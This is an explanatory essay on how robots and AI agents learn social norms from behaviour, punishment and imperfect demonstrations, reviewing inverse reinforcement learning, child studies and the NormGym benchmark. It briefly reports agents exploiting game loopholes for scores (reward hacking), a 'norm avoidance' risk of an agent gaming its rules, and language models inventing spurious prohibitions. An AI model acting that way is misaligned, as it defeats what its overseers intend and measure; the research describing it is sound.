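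A robot in a pharmacy could use this method to estimate how much order of arrival matters relative to a customer's need, by watching whom the pharmacist lets through. But someone has to list the candidate norms first, and the running time grows exponentially with the number of norms.

### Why did they take the long way round?

Suppose the robot already knows that the customers want to reach the counter quickly. If they all take a longer route than they need to, something must be keeping them off the shorter one. Scobee and Sastry (2019) turn this reasoning into a method in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The method assumes the goal is known and looks for the prohibitions that best explain why people did not pursue it more directly.

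Suppose customers can reach the counter through a staff aisle in one minute, along the main aisle in three minutes, or round the back of the shop in six. If they lose a point per minute and follow Ziebart and colleagues' exponential formula, about 88% should use the staff aisle, 12% the main aisle and 0.6% the back. The robot sees ten customers all take the main aisle. The chance of this is about one in two billion if the staff aisle is allowed, and 62% if it is off limits.

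Banning the route round the back as well would raise the chance to 100%. Judged by fit alone, the best explanation of any record is that everything people didn't do is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding prohibitions one at a time. According to *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), their search starts with no prohibitions and at each step adds the one that most increases the probability of the demonstrations. It stops when the next one would improve the fit by less than a threshold. In the pharmacy, banning the staff aisle improves the fit by 2.1 on Scobee and Sastry's measure, and banning the back improves it by a further 0.05. They used a threshold of 0.1 in their tests, so the search would stop after banning the staff aisle.

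Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking across a room, with and without an obstacle on the floor. The program used the walks without the obstacle to learn how people trade off distance. From the other walks, it correctly inferred a barrier in the middle of the room, but also three forbidden squares that were not part of it. This shows that the method works on real human movement, though the test involved a physical obstacle rather than a norm. Scobee and Sastry deliberately use the term "constraint" for both what is impossible and what is prohibited. A car that never goes above 100 km/h may have a law-abiding driver or a weak engine, and the method cannot distinguish between the two.

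The method also fails to learn a prohibition if any demonstration violates it. If one customer in ten uses the staff aisle, the robot has to conclude that the aisle is open to everyone. Glazier and colleagues solve this by inferring penalties instead of bans. Their method finds the reward function that best explains the behaviour, then subtracts the known reward for the goal to get the penalty. In the pharmacy, one customer in ten using the staff aisle implies a penalty of about 4.2 points. The robot would then predict that most customers would use the aisle if it saved them ten minutes. This suits rules that people break in emergencies, such as speed limits, but the method treats every rule as one that a large enough benefit can outweigh.

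The method of Glazier and his co-authors also works when actions sometimes fail, as does the one in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021). Learned penalties can carry over to new settings. Glazier and his co-authors had an agent learn penalties on one grid, then moved the start, the goal, the coloured squares and the forbidden squares. Given demonstrations on the new grid, the agent learned faster and did better than one that started from scratch.

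### Obligated, permitted or forbidden

*Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (Scheutz and Little, 2025) applies a much simpler rule and does not assume a known goal. If demonstrators always take the same action in a given state, the learner treats that action as obligatory. If they take different actions there, each one is permitted. Any action the learner has never seen in that state is forbidden. As the learner watches more people, some obligations become permissions, and it never has to start again.

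Researchers tested this in a simulated supermarket where an agent had to fetch a basket. After 1,000 demonstrations, the agent had found an obligated action in 278 of the 349 squares where it might have to choose one. It had few decisions left to practise, and it completed the task almost every time from the start, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 attempts to become reliable. The agent also broke no norms while learning. On a full shopping trip, an ordinary learner could commit more than 50 violations in a single early attempt. A maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning program took about 50 hours on the basket task.

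These are large practical gains, but most of the "obligations" are probably not obligations. The demonstrator was a program trained to reach the basket quickly, so the learner inferred that it must walk north wherever north was the shortest way. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action their learner labels obligatory may just be the best one. Constraint inference avoids this mistake by assuming that the shopper wants to reach the basket, which already explains why she walks north.

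Their second algorithm looks for more general obligations. It compares several shopping trips, finds the places they all passed through, and identifies what changed between each of these places and the next. From two trips with different shopping lists, it inferred that a shopper must at some point get a basket, put food in it, pay and leave. A robot with these rules could explain that it had to pay before leaving, which is much more useful than a rule about walking north. But the rules would also require it to buy something, because both shoppers did. Observing a single customer who left without buying anything would correct this mistake.

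### Learning the exceptions

Even a genuine rule has exceptions, such as letting an urgent patient go first. The algorithm in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* learns these exceptions from records of behaviour, but someone has to give it the norm. It builds a graph in which each fact about a situation is an argument that can attack other arguments. In a pharmacy, "this customer is urgent" might attack "serve in order of arrival". The algorithm starts with a graph that contains only the decision and adds attacks one at a time, searching for the graph that correctly predicts the most recorded decisions. If several graphs tie, it chooses the one with the fewest attacks.

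The method was about as accurate as a conventional classifier on six standard datasets, but these covered subjects such as wine and medical diagnosis. The test closest to ethics used 200 dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. The graph predicted 98.4% of the test decisions. In one dilemma, its output was to spare two people who were crossing legally rather than five who were crossing illegally. The explanation was that the two were crossing legally and that the number of children was the same either way. This lets readers who think the number of people should matter more identify the reasoning they disagree with.

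In the full pipeline, software advisers represent different stakeholders, such as the user and the manufacturer. They use graphs like these to judge whether a norm applies in the current situation, and an agent that learns by trial and error takes their judgments into account. The thesis also describes the risk of "norm avoidance", in which an agent exploits its norms. For example, a robot that had learned that urgent customers may go first could put off every errand until it became urgent.

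### Rules that nobody is tempted to break

Behaviour reveals a prohibition only where someone would have gained by breaking it. In one of Scobee and Sastry's tests, agents crossed a grid from bottom left to bottom right, and the rules forbade moving diagonally up and left. The program never found this rule, because hardly any agents heading right would make that move anyway. Glazier and his co-authors did not count the prohibitions their method missed, because the demonstrations may contain no information about places far from any sensible route.

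Comparing people with a random agent, as Kasenberg and Scheutz do, does not solve this problem. Customers avoid walking backwards and random agents don't, so the learner would find a pattern but could not tell whether walking backwards is forbidden or merely pointless. Similarly, if decent customers never read other people's prescriptions, the learner could not tell whether a rule forbids it or they just have no wish to.

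Inferring rules from behaviour is most dangerous when the learner can do things that its demonstrators cannot. No customer can reach across the counter and take a package off the shelf, so a learner can't tell from their behaviour whether that is allowed. A robot with a two-metre arm could save five minutes by doing it.

Some norms are also arbitrary, so a learner cannot guess them by asking what would cause harm. *Reading the Room* (2026) reports that language models are especially poor at learning such rules from observation alone. *NormGym* (2026), which tests AI agents on 50 invented norms, also shows them sanctions, which are visible reactions to a breach, such as blame or a penalty. Watching people comply can narrow down the possible rules, but a sanction is direct evidence that the community forbids what someone just did.

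## What do compliance, violations and punishment each reveal?

Suppose the pharmacy has a strip of blue floor in front of the counter, and the robot has to learn whether customers may walk on it. The robot can watch people keep off the strip, and it can watch how others react if someone crosses. It can compare these observations using a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a prohibition exists divided by its probability if there is none.

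### Twenty avoidances or one punishment

The strip lies on the shortest route for some customers, so suppose a person who knows of no rule would cross it on 20% of visits. Suppose also that nobody who knows of a rule would break it. The chance that ten customers in a row keep off is then 100% if there is a prohibition and 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, if there is none. Seeing all ten keep off therefore favours a prohibition by about 9 to 1.

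Then a customer crosses the strip and the pharmacist tells him off. If staff punish 90% of breaches and 1% of innocent acts, the punishment favours a prohibition by 0.90/0.01, or 90 to 1. The robot would have to watch about 20 avoidances to learn as much. Punishment is also just as informative when few people are tempted. If only 1% of unaware customers would cross the strip, ten avoidances favour a prohibition by just 1.1 to 1, but one punishment still favours it by 90 to 1.

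The 90 to 1 leaves out the crossing itself, which is evidence that there is no rule. If customers who know of a prohibition still cross on 2% of visits, the observations compare as follows:

| What the robot sees | Probability with a prohibition | Probability without one | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten customers keep off | 0.82 | 0.11 | Prohibition, 7.6 to 1 |
| One customer crosses and staff punish him | 0.018 | 0.002 | Prohibition, 9 to 1 |
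| One customer crosses and nobody reacts | 0.002 | 0.198 | No prohibition, 99 to 1 |

A punished crossing now provides only slightly more evidence than ten avoidances. The full 90 to 1 ratio applies when the crossing itself is uninformative, such as when the offender is clearly a newcomer or when the robot itself crossed the strip to see what would happen.

The robot's conclusion should also depend on how likely it thought a prohibition was at the start. Shops rarely forbid patches of floor, so it might begin at odds of 100 to 1 against a prohibition. Ten avoidances that together favor a prohibition by 9 to 1 would raise the probability to about 8%, and a punishment that favors it by 90 to 1 would raise it to 47%.

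Watching other customers is still useful after a punishment. If the offender was shouting into his phone as he crossed the strip, the robot can't tell from the telling-off whether the pharmacist objected to the shouting or the crossing. If later customers shout into their phones and nobody reacts, the crossing becomes the better explanation. The robot should count ten customers who each follow the person in front as one observation, because they have made only one independent choice.

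### Three-year-olds and the snail shell

Young children need much less evidence than this. Marco Schmidt and three colleagues ran two experiments, each with 48 three-year-olds, for *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*. In the second, an adult took junk out of a rubbish bag, laughed at it and did something pointless with it, such as pushing a broken snail shell along with a flat piece of wood. For some children, the adult demonstrated the action, making eye contact and saying "Look!". Others happened to see a stranger at the next table do it, either on purpose or by accident with an "Oops!". A puppet then moved the shell differently. The researchers counted the trials, out of four, in which each child protested, for example by correcting the puppet or telling on it.

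| Where the objects came from | Demonstration | Deliberate, seen by chance | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adult's own bag (first experiment) | 1.56 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| A rubbish bag (second experiment) | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

Children protested significantly more after deliberate actions than after accidents, so they were not just correcting anything unfamiliar. Whether the adult was teaching them made no significant difference. Even after a deliberate action with junk, they protested in fewer than one in four trials. Schmidt and his colleagues suggest that some children may have been too shy to protest.

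A single arbitrary action is no evidence that a norm exists. Suppose there are ten equally natural ways to move a snail shell. If there is no norm, an adult has a one-in-ten chance of choosing any particular way. The chance is the same if there is a norm but the child has no idea which way it requires. The child can learn from the action what the norm would be, but not whether there is one. If a second adult independently moved the shell in the same way, that would favour a norm by 10 to 1. The children who protested after seeing one adult must already have expected deliberate actions of this kind to follow norms.

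Expectations about approval appear even earlier. In *Preverbal infants’ understanding of social norms*, Köster and Hepach (2024) measured the pupils of 11-month-olds, which widen in surprise. The infants were surprised when others disapproved of and excluded someone who behaved like everyone else, or approved of and included someone who behaved differently.

Children also act on what they infer. Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025), in *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, report that brief exposure to a new setting is enough to change how children behave there. According to *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children*, young children give more weight to what a group does than to how it reacts, at least when they see it only in passing.

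### Bandura's rewarded and punished attackers

In 1965, the psychologist Albert Bandura tested what children learn from seeing someone rewarded or punished. The children watched an adult attack a Bobo doll, an inflatable toy that rights itself when hit. An online textbook from Texas Wesleyan University describes what three groups of children saw next. One group saw a second adult call the attacker a "strong champion" and give out sweets and soft drinks. Another saw the second adult call the attacker a bully and spank them with a rolled-up magazine. The third group saw no consequences.

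The researchers then left each child alone with the doll. Children who had seen the attacker rewarded imitated the attack more than those who had seen the attacker punished. Next, the researchers offered the children a reward for doing what they had seen. A chart in a Macmillan textbook, adapted from Bandura's results, shows that the children had learned more than they had first imitated. Those who had seen the attacker punished had learned as many aggressive acts as the others, according to *Albert Bandura*, a page from the University of Texas at El Paso.

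The punishment changed what the children did but not what they knew. A robot can use this knowledge, since it has to recognise a breach to avoid one. But the children held back only until an adult offered them a reward for hitting the doll. They may have taken the offer as permission, or the spanking may have taught them only that hitting can lead to punishment. A learner that merely weighs punishment against reward will break the rule whenever the reward seems greater.

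### How far a rule extends

A learner who knows that an act broke a rule still has to work out what else the rule covers. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues) explains how people do this using the size principle, by which the narrowest hypothesis that fits the examples is the most probable, other things being equal. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules*, gives the example of a friend who picks one of several dice, with six to ten sides, and rolls it twelve times without getting more than five. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but the six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to do so as the ten-sided one ((10/6)¹²).

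The same reasoning applies to the difference between doing something and allowing it. A rule about pushing in might forbid only pushing in, or it might also forbid letting others push in. Suppose half of all breaches of the wider rule are cases of letting others push in. Four examples in a row of people pushing in then favour the narrower rule by 16 to 1 (2⁴). The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes the experiments by Nichols and his colleagues, in which participants saw examples of someone's action causing a bad outcome. Participants extended the rule to other actions and outcomes, but not to people who failed to prevent an outcome.

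In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that a single example was enough for participants to reach this conclusion. By the figures above, one example favors it by only 2 to 1, so the participants probably expected rules to be about actions before they saw any. Ayars and Nichols suggest that this expectation need not be innate, because people could have learned it from the rules they already know, most of which are about actions. May points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. A robot that watches only for actions would miss them.

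Learners infer whom a rule covers partly from who gets caught breaking it. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) showed 480 adults an island that, in most versions, had two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore ribbons. Participants saw four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, with the message that this was against the rule. They applied the rule to the other group 48% of the time when the violators' group made up 80% of the island, but only 28% of the time when it made up 20%.

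If the rule covered everyone and the four were a random sample of ribbon-wearers, the chance of all four coming from a 20% minority would be 0.2⁴, or one in 625. A strict Bayesian with no prior preference would almost never have extended the rule to the other group, so the participants applied it more broadly than the evidence warranted. In a second study with 120 children, seven- and eight-year-olds considered the group's size, while five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone.

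In real life, the offenders people see punished are rarely a random sample. If the pharmacy's guard stops only teenagers for crossing the blue strip, a learner that relies on the size principle will conclude that adults are allowed to cross it.

Learners also have to decide about acts that no example covers. In *Unspoken Rules*, participants who had learned prohibitions inferred that any other act was permitted, while those who had learned permissions inferred that any other act was forbidden. A robot that learned only from punishments and reasoned the same way would assume it could reach across the counter with its two-metre arm until somebody stopped it.

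### Learners that infer too many norms

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built artificial agents that learn norms from conduct alone, without any punishments. Each agent assumes that the others know the norms and follow them while pursuing their own interests. For each possible norm, it calculates how good each action would be for someone who followed that norm, and predicts that better actions are exponentially more likely. It then updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

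new belief in a norm ∝ old belief × probability of the observed actions if that norm holds

The agents lived in a simulated orchard, where apples grew back more slowly as the river got dirtier. Three experienced agents followed five norms. One prohibited taking apples from another agent's territory, and another required cleaners to clean the river once it was more than 30% dirty. A newcomer that considered 68 possible norms learned most of the five by watching them for 300 steps, whereas agents that learn norms by trial and error need millions of steps.

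By the end, the newcomer was at least 95% sure of 83% of the real norms on average. But only 32% of the norms it was this sure of were real (roughly four real norms and nine false ones).

Part of the reason was that the newcomer mistook facts about its surroundings for rules. The cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so nobody walked about while it was more than 55% dirty, and the newcomer concluded that this was forbidden. It also judged each norm as if it were the only one in force. Suppose the robot in the pharmacy is considering "keep off the blue strip" and "keep off all coloured floor". Either norm would explain why customers avoid the strip, so a learner that assesses them separately will believe both. To avoid this, the newcomer would have had to compare about 300 billion billion combinations of norms.

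The newcomer also failed to learn one real norm, that farmers must pay their cleaner in apples. Paying was hard because farmers had to run after the cleaner, and the newcomer often took their failure to pay as a sign that they had no duty to do so. After 300 steps, it gave the norm an average probability of only 40%.

In a further test, agents died and untrained ones replaced them. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations faded even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because only agents in a particular role ever demonstrated them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also put three learners together with no norms to copy. Each tried following possible norms, and the three eventually converged on a shared set, much of which served no purpose. Like the three-year-olds, the learners inferred norms where none existed, but these became real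 norms because all three learners acted on them.

### Fifty arbitrary norms in a café

*NormGym* tests whether AI agents can learn its 50 invented norms from conduct and punishment together. The norms are arbitrary so that a language model cannot rely on customs it learned in training.

| Type of norm | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Leave only through the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Move only on even-numbered turns |
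| Coordination | 16 | Queue in a zigzag |
| Allocation | 11 | Leave through the door assigned to your shirt colour |

The newcomer enters a simulated café with five to nine other customers and has goals to reach, such as ordering and then leaving. Anyone who breaks the norm is marked with a red X for one step. The newcomer also loses 20 points each time it breaks the norm, twice what it earns for reaching a goal. At least one other customer ignores the norm, so the newcomer can see others being punished. After each of 200 steps, a language model playing the newcomer can revise its written description of the norm.

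The researchers then keep that description unchanged and test the model on three new runs in the café and three in another building, such as a bank. They arrange each run so that the shortest route breaks the norm. The model succeeds only if it completes its errands without ever breaking the norm.

| Newcomer | Success in the café | Success in another building | Errands completed in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
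| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human on each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

Four smaller open models succeeded in at most 4% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did about twice as well when the researchers told it the norm, so it struggled mainly with finding the norm, not following it. Fifty people tried two norms each, from a set of 25. Their results show that people can solve the tasks, but the human figure overstates how well a typical person does because the researchers counted only the best performance on each norm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have newer models than the ones in the table.

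The researchers also trained a conventional reinforcement learner on each norm for a million steps. Without penalties for breaking the norm and colliding, it completed nearly all its errands in the café but usually broke the norm. With penalties, its two versions completed only 11% and 16% of their errands and succeeded in 8% and 13% of runs. They stood still for about 55% of steps, so they had probably learned that moving was risky without learning which moves to avoid.

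### The 173 moves that changed nothing

The language models' descriptions of the norm improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then levelled off while still not fully accurate, although the models kept breaking the norm and getting penalties. The descriptions improved most after a model's own breaches, less after other customers' breaches and hardly at all after compliance. Human participants said they had relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own experience.

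A sensible learner would also give more weight to its own penalties than to a single act of compliance, which provides evidence of only 1.25 to 1 in the pharmacy example. The prompt also drew the model's attention to these penalties.

But compliance should have counted as evidence, especially when it contradicted a rule that a model had inferred. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that nobody could move within six squares of a member of another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other customers made 173 such moves without getting a red X. Since *NormGym* marks every breach, the first of these moves disproved the rule. Even assuming that only 90% of breaches are marked, each move would have counted about 10 to 1 against the rule. The model dropped it only at step 96, after it was penalized itself.

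The models had access to only the last ten steps and a short record of earlier penalties, which may have made it harder for them to learn from compliance. But this limit does not explain the 173 moves. Other customers made about three of them per step, so each model would have had roughly thirty in memory at any time.

Like Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer, the models inferred norms that did not exist. Claude Opus 5 often listed four or more rules, and 43% of the rules it stated were spurious. In one run, it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, then added unfounded rules about the exit route and areas to avoid. Claude still had the best score, perhaps because obeying an unnecessary prohibition often means only a detour.

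Further training helped only a little. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. It did best when trained both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other customers' actions broke the norm. That training raised its accuracy at judging others from 53% to 84%, but raised its success in the café only from zero to 13.7% (seven of 51 runs). It still learned almost nothing about the norm from watching others. A larger model might benefit more from the same training.

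### Silly rules, unpunished wrongs and unjust punishments

*NormGym* is easier than real life in some ways, because its norms never change and every breach brings an immediate, public penalty. Its norms still resemble many real ones. Researchers call a norm a "silly rule" if a community enforces it even though it prevents no harm. *NormGym* cites rules about what to wear on one's head and how far to stand from a stranger, and notes that people punish breaches of such rules as seriously as breaches of rules that prevent harm.

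The strength of a reaction is therefore a poor guide to how much a rule matters. If a child fell on the blue strip, a robot that had observed only scoldings would have no evidence that it should cross to help.

Silly rules can give a newcomer some idea of how reliably people in a town enforce their rules. The newcomer might wait years to see how the town treats thieves, but can see within a day whether anyone objects when a customer breaks a rule about the shape of a queue.

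Without that information, it is hard to interpret a lack of punishment. Suppose a customer crosses the strip and nobody reacts. If staff punish 90% of breaches, this is evidence of about 10 to 1 against a prohibition. If they punish only 5%, it is almost no evidence, although a punishment would still favour a prohibition by 5 to 1. Many wrongs go unpunished because nobody notices them, as when a customer quietly reads someone else's prescription, or because the victim is afraid to object. A learner that expects every wrong to provoke a reaction will conclude that these acts are acceptable.

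Punishments of innocent people also weaken the evidence. If a bad-tempered pharmacist tells off 30% of customers who have done nothing wrong, a telling-off favours a prohibition by only 3 to 1. The robot could check whether other customers take the pharmacist's side and watch what they do when he is out. If they cross the strip once he leaves, they were probably avoiding trouble with him rather than following a norm they accept.

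These checks fail when a whole community supports an unjust punishment. If everyone in the shop shouts at a woman because of her religion whenever she joins the queue, the robot will learn, quickly and correctly, that this community forbids her to queue. In Nichols's account of moral learning, the evidence is mainly what parents or society treat as a violation, and May objects that this is not necessarily a good guide to ethics. He argues that many Americans came to accept gay people after someone they already loved and respected came out, because they could not reconcile those feelings with rejecting others in the same position. He thinks being told that a rule covered more people than they had thought had little to do with the change.

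## How can a learner do better than the imperfect people it watches?

Most customers in the pharmacy mean to behave well and sometimes fall short. A robot that copies them will fall short about as often, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis warn that it may repeat its demonstrators' errors, particularly in unusual cases. Researchers have tried to learn better conduct from imperfect demonstrations by pooling many people's choices, learning from a ranking of their attempts, estimating who is good at what, and discarding the worst parts of the demonstrations. Each method depends on an assumption about how people go wrong, and these assumptions are easier to defend for chess or robot control than for morals.

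### Taking the commonest choice

Suppose the pharmacy opens a second counter and customers have to guess whether to form one line or two. Each guesses without looking at what the others do and has a 60% chance of being right. If 101 customers guess, the majority's choice will be right about 98% of the time.

Plain behavioural cloning does not capture this advantage. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a copier that reproduces the mixture of its demonstrators' choices never scores higher than the best of them, because its expected score is the average of theirs. To benefit from the crowd, the copier has to favour the most common action more strongly than its demonstrators do. Designers do this by lowering the temperature, which controls how random the agent's choices are. At temperature τ, the agent typically raises each learned probability to the power 1/τ and rescales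 the results to add up to 1. If customers queue on 80% of visits, the robot queues on 80% at τ = 1, 94% at τ = 0.5 and almost all as τ approaches zero.

Choosing the most common action in each situation removes the occasional mistakes of a single demonstrator who is otherwise right. It can also combine the strengths of different people. Suppose three customers each know how to behave in a different one of three equally common situations, and pick at random among five actions in the other two. Each customer is right 47% of the time. But in every situation, the right action makes up 47% of their combined choices and each wrong action makes up 13%, so the most common action is always right.

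Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained networks to predict the next move from text records of games on Lichess, without showing them the board or the rules. Each network learned only from games between players rated below a ceiling. At a temperature close to zero, the networks with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. The gain came mostly from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions.

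The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because its players were too alike, and they measured less variety in its training games. A player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but stronger players differ from a player rated 1500 in more than random mistakes. They add that their results show only the removal of errors and are not evidence that a network can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

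Pooling people's choices makes things worse when they share a moral fault, as they often do. If customers push in on 60% of visits, a robot that copies them at ordinary temperature will also push in on 60% of visits, but at a temperature near zero it will push in every time. Watching more customers would only make the robot more certain that pushing in is the most common choice. People also influence one another, so their errors are not independent. In the littered hospital garage, a single stooge may have been enough to turn littering from a minority choice into the majority choice, and a robot following the majority would then have littered too.

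Pooling therefore suits mistakes like those of the clumsy customer with the shopping bags, which are unrelated to other people's mistakes. The robot cannot tell from a count of choices whether a rare choice is a slip from a good custom or an exception to a bad one.

### Learning from a ranking

People who behave badly can often still tell better conduct from worse. The weak-willed customer, for example, could sort recordings of her own visits by how ashamed she is of them. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX that turns such an ordering into a reward function. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations look nearly as good as possible. T-REX looks for one that gives higher totals to the demonstrations that rank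 higher, by minimising

L(θ) = −Σ ln [ exp R(j) / (exp R(i) + exp R(j)) ], summed over pairs in which j ranks above i

R(i) is the total reward that a neural network with parameters θ assigns to the states in demonstration i. The fraction is the predicted probability that a judge would prefer j. If the two totals are equal, the prediction is 50% and the pair adds 0.69 to the loss. If j's total is one point higher, the prediction is 73% and the pair adds 0.31.

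Suppose the weak-willed customer pushes past four people on one visit, three on another and one on a third, and ranks the visits from worst to best in that order. A reward of −1 for each person she pushes past fits her ranking. A robot that maximises this reward pushes past nobody, even though she pushed past someone on every recorded visit.

But she also spends longer in the shop when she passes fewer people, so a reward of 1 for each minute in the shop fits her ranking too. A robot that maximised this reward would never leave. T-REX failed in a similar way on the video game *Pong*, where it learned a reward that favoured long games without a clear win or loss.

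Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, then removed the need for a judge. Their method, D-REX, creates its own ranking:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations by behavioural cloning.
2. Make the policy act at random on a fraction ε of steps, and record many runs at several values of ε.
3. Rank runs with less noise above runs with more.
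4. Learn a reward from this ranking with T-REX, and train a new policy to maximise it.

Whatever becomes rarer as the noise increases is probably what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. Anything equally common at every noise level probably doesn't matter.

In both studies, the Atari demonstrators were programs that had only partly learned to play. The studies used different demonstrations, so the table gives the best score in each set.

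| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beam Rider* | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| *Breakout* | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| *Enduro* | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| *Hero* | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| *Pong* | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| *Q\*bert* | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| *Seaquest* | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| *Space Invaders* | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

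D-REX also beat its best demonstration on two simulated robots. These results were impressive at the time because the agents far outperformed their demonstrators without seeing the score. But each figure is the best of three training runs, and the huge scores on *Q\*bert* came from tricks. D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. T-REX repeatedly lured an enemy off the edge, which no demonstration had shown, and its learned reward for the game predicted true scores poorly. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned what its demonstrator wanted.

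The D-REX paper also gives a condition that guarantees an improvement. The demonstrator must fall short of the best possible total by more than

ε_Φ + 2e/(1 − γ)

where e is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, γ is the discount factor, and ε_Φ measures how far the new policy's behaviour is from the best policy's. With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.05, the second term alone is 1 point. If the demonstrator is only half a point short of perfect, the guarantee does not apply. A robot can therefore try to improve on the weak-willed customer with more confidence than on someone close to an exemplar.

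### Who decides the ranking?

T-REX needs a ranking that is mostly right. In one simulated robot task, it worked even with errors in up to about 15% of pairs. Brown and colleagues also paid online workers to compare videos of the Atari games. They used the most common of six answers for each pair, discarding ties and pairs where that answer was "Not Sure". The resulting rankings were 63% to 88% accurate, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of eight games.

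Those workers were estimating a score that existed, so one could count their errors. People who rank moral conduct may disagree because they hold different standards. Suppose judges compare a visit where a customer lets the feverish man go first with one where she keeps her place. If a share q of them prefer the first visit, the loss is smallest when its total exceeds the second's by ln(q/(1 − q)). That is 0.85 points if 70% prefer it and zero if they are evenly split. But judges would also split evenly over which hand she used to pay, so the robot would treat a question people feel strongly about as if it made no difference.

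A learner can rank demonstrations without human judges by assuming that people improve over time. Brown and colleagues ranked a learning program's later demonstrations above its earlier ones, and on simulated robots T-REX mostly did about as well with this ranking as with the true one. The assumption would suit a robot watching a child learn to take turns, but it would also teach the robot to steal if it watched someone getting better at shoplifting.

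D-REX assumes that adding random noise to behaviour makes it worse. This can fail for moral norms when most people break the norm. If customers queue on 90% of visits, choosing at random between queueing and pushing in lowers that rate towards 50%, and D-REX correctly infers that queueing is good. If they queue on only 30% of visits, noise raises the rate, and D-REX infers that queueing is bad. The assumption can also fail when wrongdoing takes skill, because noise makes it less successful. A pickpocket whose hand jerks at random steals fewer wallets, so D-REX would infer that stealing wallets is good.

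### Estimating who is good at what

A robot that knows which customer made which visit need not treat them all alike. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give the example of a household where one person is good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming. Their method estimates each person's expertise in each situation while it learns the best policy. It assumes that person i acts as follows:

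π_i(a | s) = ρ π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ)/|A|

Here π* is the best policy, |A| is the number of possible actions, and ρ is the person's expertise in state s, between 0 and 1. Someone with ρ = 1 follows the best policy, and someone with ρ = 0 acts at random. The program describes each situation by the skills it requires and each person by how much of each skill they have, and calculates ρ from how well the two match. It adjusts these descriptions and its estimate of the best policy together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

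Suppose one customer queues on 95 of 100 visits and another on 55. If the best policy is always to queue, their expertise levels are 0.9 and 0.1. A learner that copied both equally would queue on 75% of visits, whereas this method learns mainly from the steadier customer. These visits alone don't show whether the best policy is to queue always or only 95% of the time, because both fit equally well with different expertise levels. Observing the customers in other situations that call for the same skills can sometimes settle the question.

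Beliaev and colleagues tested the method on simulated grids, robot tasks demonstrated by people, and chess endgames. It did better than competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, with an average improvement of 7%. This useful gain came only from knowing which demonstrator took each action.

The method identifies expertise by consistency, so it works when poor conduct is random but can mistake a consistent wrongdoer for an expert. Suppose the robot watches 50 half-hearted customers, who each queue on 55 of 100 visits, and one determined queue-jumper, who pushes in on 95 of 100. Queuing is the most common choice overall. But the half-hearted customers' records look nearly random, so treating them as random hardly reduces the fit, while treating the queue-jumper as random reduces it greatly. The method therefore identifies him as the expert, and it would take 99 half-hearted customers to outweigh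 him.

Letting expertise vary with the situation is right for morals, since people can be honest about money and cruel to their families. But the learner has to guess which situations a single skill covers. Jean Vanier's work with people with intellectual disabilities seemed to show great skill in caring for others. If the learner had treated that work and his private dealings with women as one skill, his public record would have raised its estimate of him in the situations where he abused people.

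Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, also allow for a consistent bias in what each person values. Suppose three customers act as if honesty were worth 6, 4 and 2 points. A true value of 4 fits this with biases of 2, 0 and −2, but a true value of 8 fits just as well with biases of −2, −4 and −6. The learner therefore can't detect a bias that everyone shares without a further assumption.

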